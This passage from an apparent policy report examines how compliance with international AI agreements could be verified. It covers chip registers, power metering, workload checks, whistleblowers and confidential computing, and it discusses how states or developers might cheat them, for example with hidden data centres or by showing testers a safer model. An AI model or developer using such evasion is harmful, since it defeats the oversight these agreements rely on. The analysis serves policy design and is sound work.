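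These camps overlap more than their speeches imply. The EU joined Pax Silica in June. So did Kazakhstan, whose president attended the opening of the Shanghai conference three weeks later. A medium-sized country has little reason to choose between American chips and Chinese training programmes if it can have both.

### Countries without a seat, and countries without a laboratory

In 2025 the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, drew attention to 118 countries that were outside the major discussions of AI governance. These countries, mostly poorer ones, had taken part in none of seven initiatives outside the UN, which included the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven rich countries had taken part in all seven.

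The figure of 118 is now out of date in one respect, because the Global Dialogue has done much to solve the problem of attendance. At most 75 UN members had joined any of the seven initiatives, so if 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva, at least 88 of the 118 that had joined none must have been there.

Influence is harder to share, because much of an AI negotiation depends on technical claims that few governments can check. Suppose a draft agreement requires extra safeguards for any model that can take over a company network. American testers report that a new model can't do this, and Chinese testers report that it can. A delegate from a country with no testing institute can't tell who is right. She can abstain or side with whichever of the two gives her country more help, but neither choice adds anything to the discussion of safety.

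The same gap limits what such a country can ask for. It may suspect that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in a local language, but without test results it has only an anecdote to set against the developer's benchmark. It also can't easily tell whether a proposed standard would suit its own hospitals and banks, or how much compliance would cost. And it has no evidence to exchange for other people's, which is a large part of what the testing institutes do for each other.

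Money alone won't fix this quickly. A testing institute needs people who could earn far more at an AI company, enough computing power to run long tests many times, and access to closed models before release, which developers have so far given to very few governments. Even countries with better resources struggle. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical testing and checking compliance.

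This helps explain why governments, unlike most other groups, ranked capacity-building ahead of safety before the Geneva meeting. Some want the economic benefits, and a country where few people can use AI has good reason to want clinics and schools to get it first. But for a government that can't test a model, building capacity is also the first step towards its own safety policy.

Neighbouring countries could share an institute more cheaply than 193 countries could each run their own, and several already share institutions for disease control. A Chinese state research academy launched an initiative in Geneva in July to pool testing methods and equipment worldwide. A smaller country might get useful tools from it, but would still want a second opinion on Chinese models, just as it would on American models assessed by an American laboratory. A regional institute funded by its members could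 provide that opinion if developers gave it access.

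## How compliance with an agreement could be checked

A government deciding whether to hold back needs evidence about its rivals as well as about the risk. In the stag hunt between two states, each would test its models properly only if it was more than 83% confident that the other would too. Observing what the other state does might give it that much confidence, which a signed treaty alone doesn't. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that better verification also gives governments more agreements to choose from, as it did for missiles near the end of the Cold War.

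### What each promise would require

How hard a promise is to check depends on what an outsider would have to see.

| Promise | What would confirm it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the computing used for training | The work of all large groups of AI chips adds up to declared, permitted uses | Showing that there are no hidden chips |
| Tests before release | The tested model is the one in use, and its results are accurate | The developer could swap or retrain the model afterwards |
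| Security of model files | Inspectors find working controls, and hired attackers fail to steal the files | A thief takes a copy, so the owner may notice nothing |
| Notices of serious incidents | The notices match the developer's logs and the victims' accounts | The developer may miss or hide an incident |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts and studied how to check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Their paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, is a working paper from the research organisation RAND and had not been peer reviewed. In their scheme, verifiers have to confirm that the work a country declares is real and within the rules, and that the country isn't doing other work in known or hidden data centres. A country that wants to cheat will do so wherever the checks are easiest to evade, so even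 perfect monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

Counting chips is less useful for checking whether a company secures its model files or reports incidents. Employees know whether their company enforces its security rules, so verifiers would rely more on staff who are willing to talk.

### The main methods

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How intrusive it is | Does it exist today? |
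|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Large numbers of chips going to undeclared sites | Untracked older chips, and what any chip is doing | Fairly low | Sales records do, but not an international register |
| Satellite images and power use | Large buildings, cooling equipment and unusual electricity use | Disguised or small sites, and the purpose of the work | Low from outside, higher with meters inside | Satellites do, but purpose-built meters need development |
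| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips and tampering with monitors | Sites that inspectors don't know about | High | For nuclear material, but not for an AI treaty |
| Checks on computing workloads | False claims about how a developer trained or used a model | Small undeclared projects and clever forgeries | Very high, unless technology hides the data | Only in parts |
| Third-party tests | Dangerous abilities in the model supplied | Models that the developer keeps back | Moderate to high | Yes, but mostly voluntary |
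| Protected whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Secrets within a small, loyal group | Moderate | Under some national laws, but not internationally |

Inspectors would keep chip records by tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroyed them, and could exempt people who buy only a few chips. The main problem is the chips already in use. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, so a new register would start with millions of chips to trace.

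Satellites can find a large data centre, but a government could build one underground or disguise it. It could also spread training over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that this will reduce developers' efficiency only slightly. Satellite images would then be much less useful, but chip records would still work.

Inside a known data centre, verifiers could measure the electricity the chips use and compare it with an estimate of what their declared work should need. Such estimates have a margin of error, and if it were 5%, 5,000 chips in a data centre of 100,000 could be doing undeclared work without anyone noticing.

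To check the declared work, verifiers could rerun random parts of the training on their own machines and see whether the results nearly match. A developer might be able to forge records that pass this test, so verifiers would also need other checks. Devices called *network taps* could copy a sample of the data passing between chips, which verifiers would compare with the developer's account. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips.

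Chips could record their own work as well. Some already have useful security features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these would withstand a determined government. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

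Besides the usual limits of model tests, outside testers face the problem of confirming that they are testing the right model. A dishonest developer could recognise a tester's account and connect it to a safer model. Testing public products also does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

Whistleblowing needs little new technology. Published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini, and any of them might report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers meet employees regularly in person, so that a government can't easily silence them, and that employees who report violations could receive rewards. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few carefully chosen people, and such a project will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report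 dangers to the authorities. An international programme would have to protect people who report to foreigners, and many governments would treat such reports as spying.

Governments would also use their intelligence agencies, which have often alerted the IAEA to nuclear violations. Verifiers could interview staff too, but might not be able to tell who was lying.

Combining verification methods helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. If three methods each missed half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, only one violation in eight would escape all three. In practice, the failures can be related, because a government that controls the data centres, the staff and the chip supply can prepare to evade several methods at once. But it would need more people to do so, and any of them might reveal the violation.

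### How soon verification could be ready

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources, because a joint institution can show its members how it uses their contributions. Governments could not yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify then. This difficulty matters for the United States and China, whose most specific understanding so far is about human involvement in military decisions.

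The five-year estimate assumes political will. In *AI Verification* (April 2026), Harack was still calling for serious efforts to begin, so the five years may hardly have started.

Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install monitoring devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work, but that new security features inside chips would take several years to spread. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could use whistleblowers and interviews first, and that anyone cheating could probably get around the technical methods until research advances substantially.

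The two teams disagree about how much an agreement can rely on information from people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers and interviews as separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough alone. Harack and colleagues consider such methods too unreliable for an agreement to depend mainly on them. The conclusions the teams share are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage is an author of both papers.

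### Why a fixed computing threshold weakens

Many proposals limit the number of operations, or basic calculations, that a developer may use to train a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses such thresholds as a stand-in for danger because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to set better, more direct rules. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models normally start at 10^25.

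Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations because a model trained with that much computing is dangerous today. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, in two years a developer will need only 10^26 / 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25, operations to get the same result. If they become 6 times more efficient each year, the developer will need only 10^26 / 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24.

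The table also gives the number of chips needed for a three-month training run, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice.

| Time | Operations at 3 times a year | Chips | Operations at 6 times a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
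| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

After two years, a developer could therefore train an equally dangerous model with 11% or even 3% of the permitted computing power, without breaking the agreement.

Lowering the limit every year would close this gap in the rules, but verifiers would still struggle to enforce the limit. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe suit projects with thousands of chips. At the faster rate, a dangerous project would need fewer than 1,000 chips within two years, and better chips would reduce that number further. Verifiers might therefore have to monitor universities and ordinary companies.

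Nobody knows the rate precisely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A rate of 3 is close to the central estimate, and a rate of 6 is slightly above the range. At 1.8 times a year, the training run would still need almost 10,000 chips after two years. The paper's data end in 2023, and the rate may have changed since.

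Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably can't stop a given capability from eventually spreading. Verification could let them monitor the most capable models and prepare defences before similar abilities become cheap. If so, members should review the threshold at least once a year and use it mainly to decide which models need testing. A model below the threshold would not necessarily be safe.

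### The conflict between inspection and secrecy

Inspectors who can see enough to catch a violation may also learn how to copy a model or attack a data centre. Companies want to protect trade secrets, and armed forces have even more to hide. The same worry helped defeat proposals for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

One proposal for checking compliance without exposing secrets to people is *confidential computing*, which uses security features in chips to run a program on private data and release only the result. Both sides can read the program beforehand and confirm that it will reveal only, for example, whether a model passed a test. Harack reports that Britain's AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated the approach. He thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets against the United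 States or China.

For more sensitive work, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. The process would have four steps:

1. While a developer trains a model, approved equipment produces short codes from the data. Each code identifies the data, as a fingerprint identifies a person, but does not reveal it.
2. The developer gives the verifier the codes and keeps the data.
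3. The developer later brings the data to the neutral centre, where computers confirm that it matches the codes.
4. The centre runs the verifier's tests, and only the agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the building.

The developer cannot substitute more innocent data later, because the new data would not match the codes. The verifier can also keep its tests secret. A test for biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who knew the questions could train its model to pass.

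This design is clever but would be hard to build. Both sides would have to trust the equipment that produces the codes, so simple devices that they can inspect or manufacture together would help. A developer might also struggle to dispute a bare "fail" without revealing the secrets it wanted to protect.

Some proposals would go further and prevent chips from running forbidden work. Whoever controlled approval of the work could then shut down another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, which would reduce this danger but could let one party block a justified response.

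### What rivals can safely study together

Rivals might trust verification equipment more if they had designed it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of joint research: it could make AI more dangerous everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, perhaps by hiding a flaw in shared software.

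They concluded that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and shared protocols (written procedures and best practices) than on infrastructure or evaluations. Verification research mostly develops ways to confirm claims a developer has already made, so it need not make models more capable. Protocols mostly record what all sides already know.

Evaluations are riskier because testers have to get the best possible performance out of a model, and their techniques may help a rival improve its own models. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, can raise both its test scores and its usefulness. A joint test of cyberattacks might also expose weaknesses in a country's networks. One partner could use shared infrastructure, such as a cluster of chips for safety research, to build something harmful.

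Bucknall and colleagues rely on judgement here, and they did not compare the benefits of the four areas. Verification research also has risks, since a rival could hide a weakness in verification equipment and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment openly and paying people who find flaws.

Their conclusion is also relevant to any exchange of testing methods between the United States and China. The two governments could start with tests for false or biased answers, which are less sensitive than tests for cyberattacks. They could also agree on how to define an AI incident, which Bucknall and colleagues include among the protocols.

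Chinese organisations have shown some interest in verification. The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, calls for coordinated verification of safety commitments. The report doesn't represent the Chinese government, so it is only weak evidence that China would accept inspections.

### Whether verification is too weak or too late

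Much of the case against verification appears in papers that advocate it. Hackers can break security features, meters are imprecise, and employees may not report violations. Weak verification could even do harm, because an honest country might slow its AI development in the false belief that its rival had done the same.

The technology may also arrive too late. In August 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* listed developing tamper-proof hardware and trying to defeat the checks as work still to be done. Baker and colleagues listed both again in July 2025. The research grants they identified totaled at most about $14 million, less than OpenAI would spend in a month at the rate it spent on its search for past incidents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also concedes that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States can keep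 its lead through chip export controls and very strong security.

Advocates reply that verification can be imperfect as long as it is likely to catch large violations while other countries can still respond. When US Secretary of State George Shultz defended the 1987 missile treaty, he said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

Finding a secret project early enough to respond is demanding. Suppose the project needs 12 months to produce a dangerous lead, and other countries need 4 months to respond. Verifiers then have to find it within 8 months. If they have a 15% chance of finding it each month, they have a 73% chance (1 − 0.85^8) of finding it in time. If the monthly chance is 5%, their chance of finding it in time is 34%.

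A 73% chance of exposure could deter a government that would lose access to chips and trade, though perhaps not one that expects winning to make those losses irrelevant. If better algorithms shortened the project to 6 months, verifiers would have only 2 months to find it. Even with a 15% chance of detection each month, their overall chance would be 28%. Faster progress in AI therefore strengthens the sceptics' case.

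False alarms also take up time. If verifiers monitored 200 data centres and wrongly suspected 1% of them each month, they would have to investigate two false alarms a month. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first and using closer inspections, temporary shutdowns or penalties only if doubts remain. Governments would need to agree on deadlines for each step, or a cheat could delay the investigation until its project was finished.

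The advocates' reply is fairly convincing for large training runs, which need thousands of chips and, for now, hundreds of people. It is much weaker for stolen model files, small projects and software inside weapons. Before governments accept a binding limit on training, they could test the monitoring equipment at one civilian data centre in each country and pay experts to find ways to cheat it.
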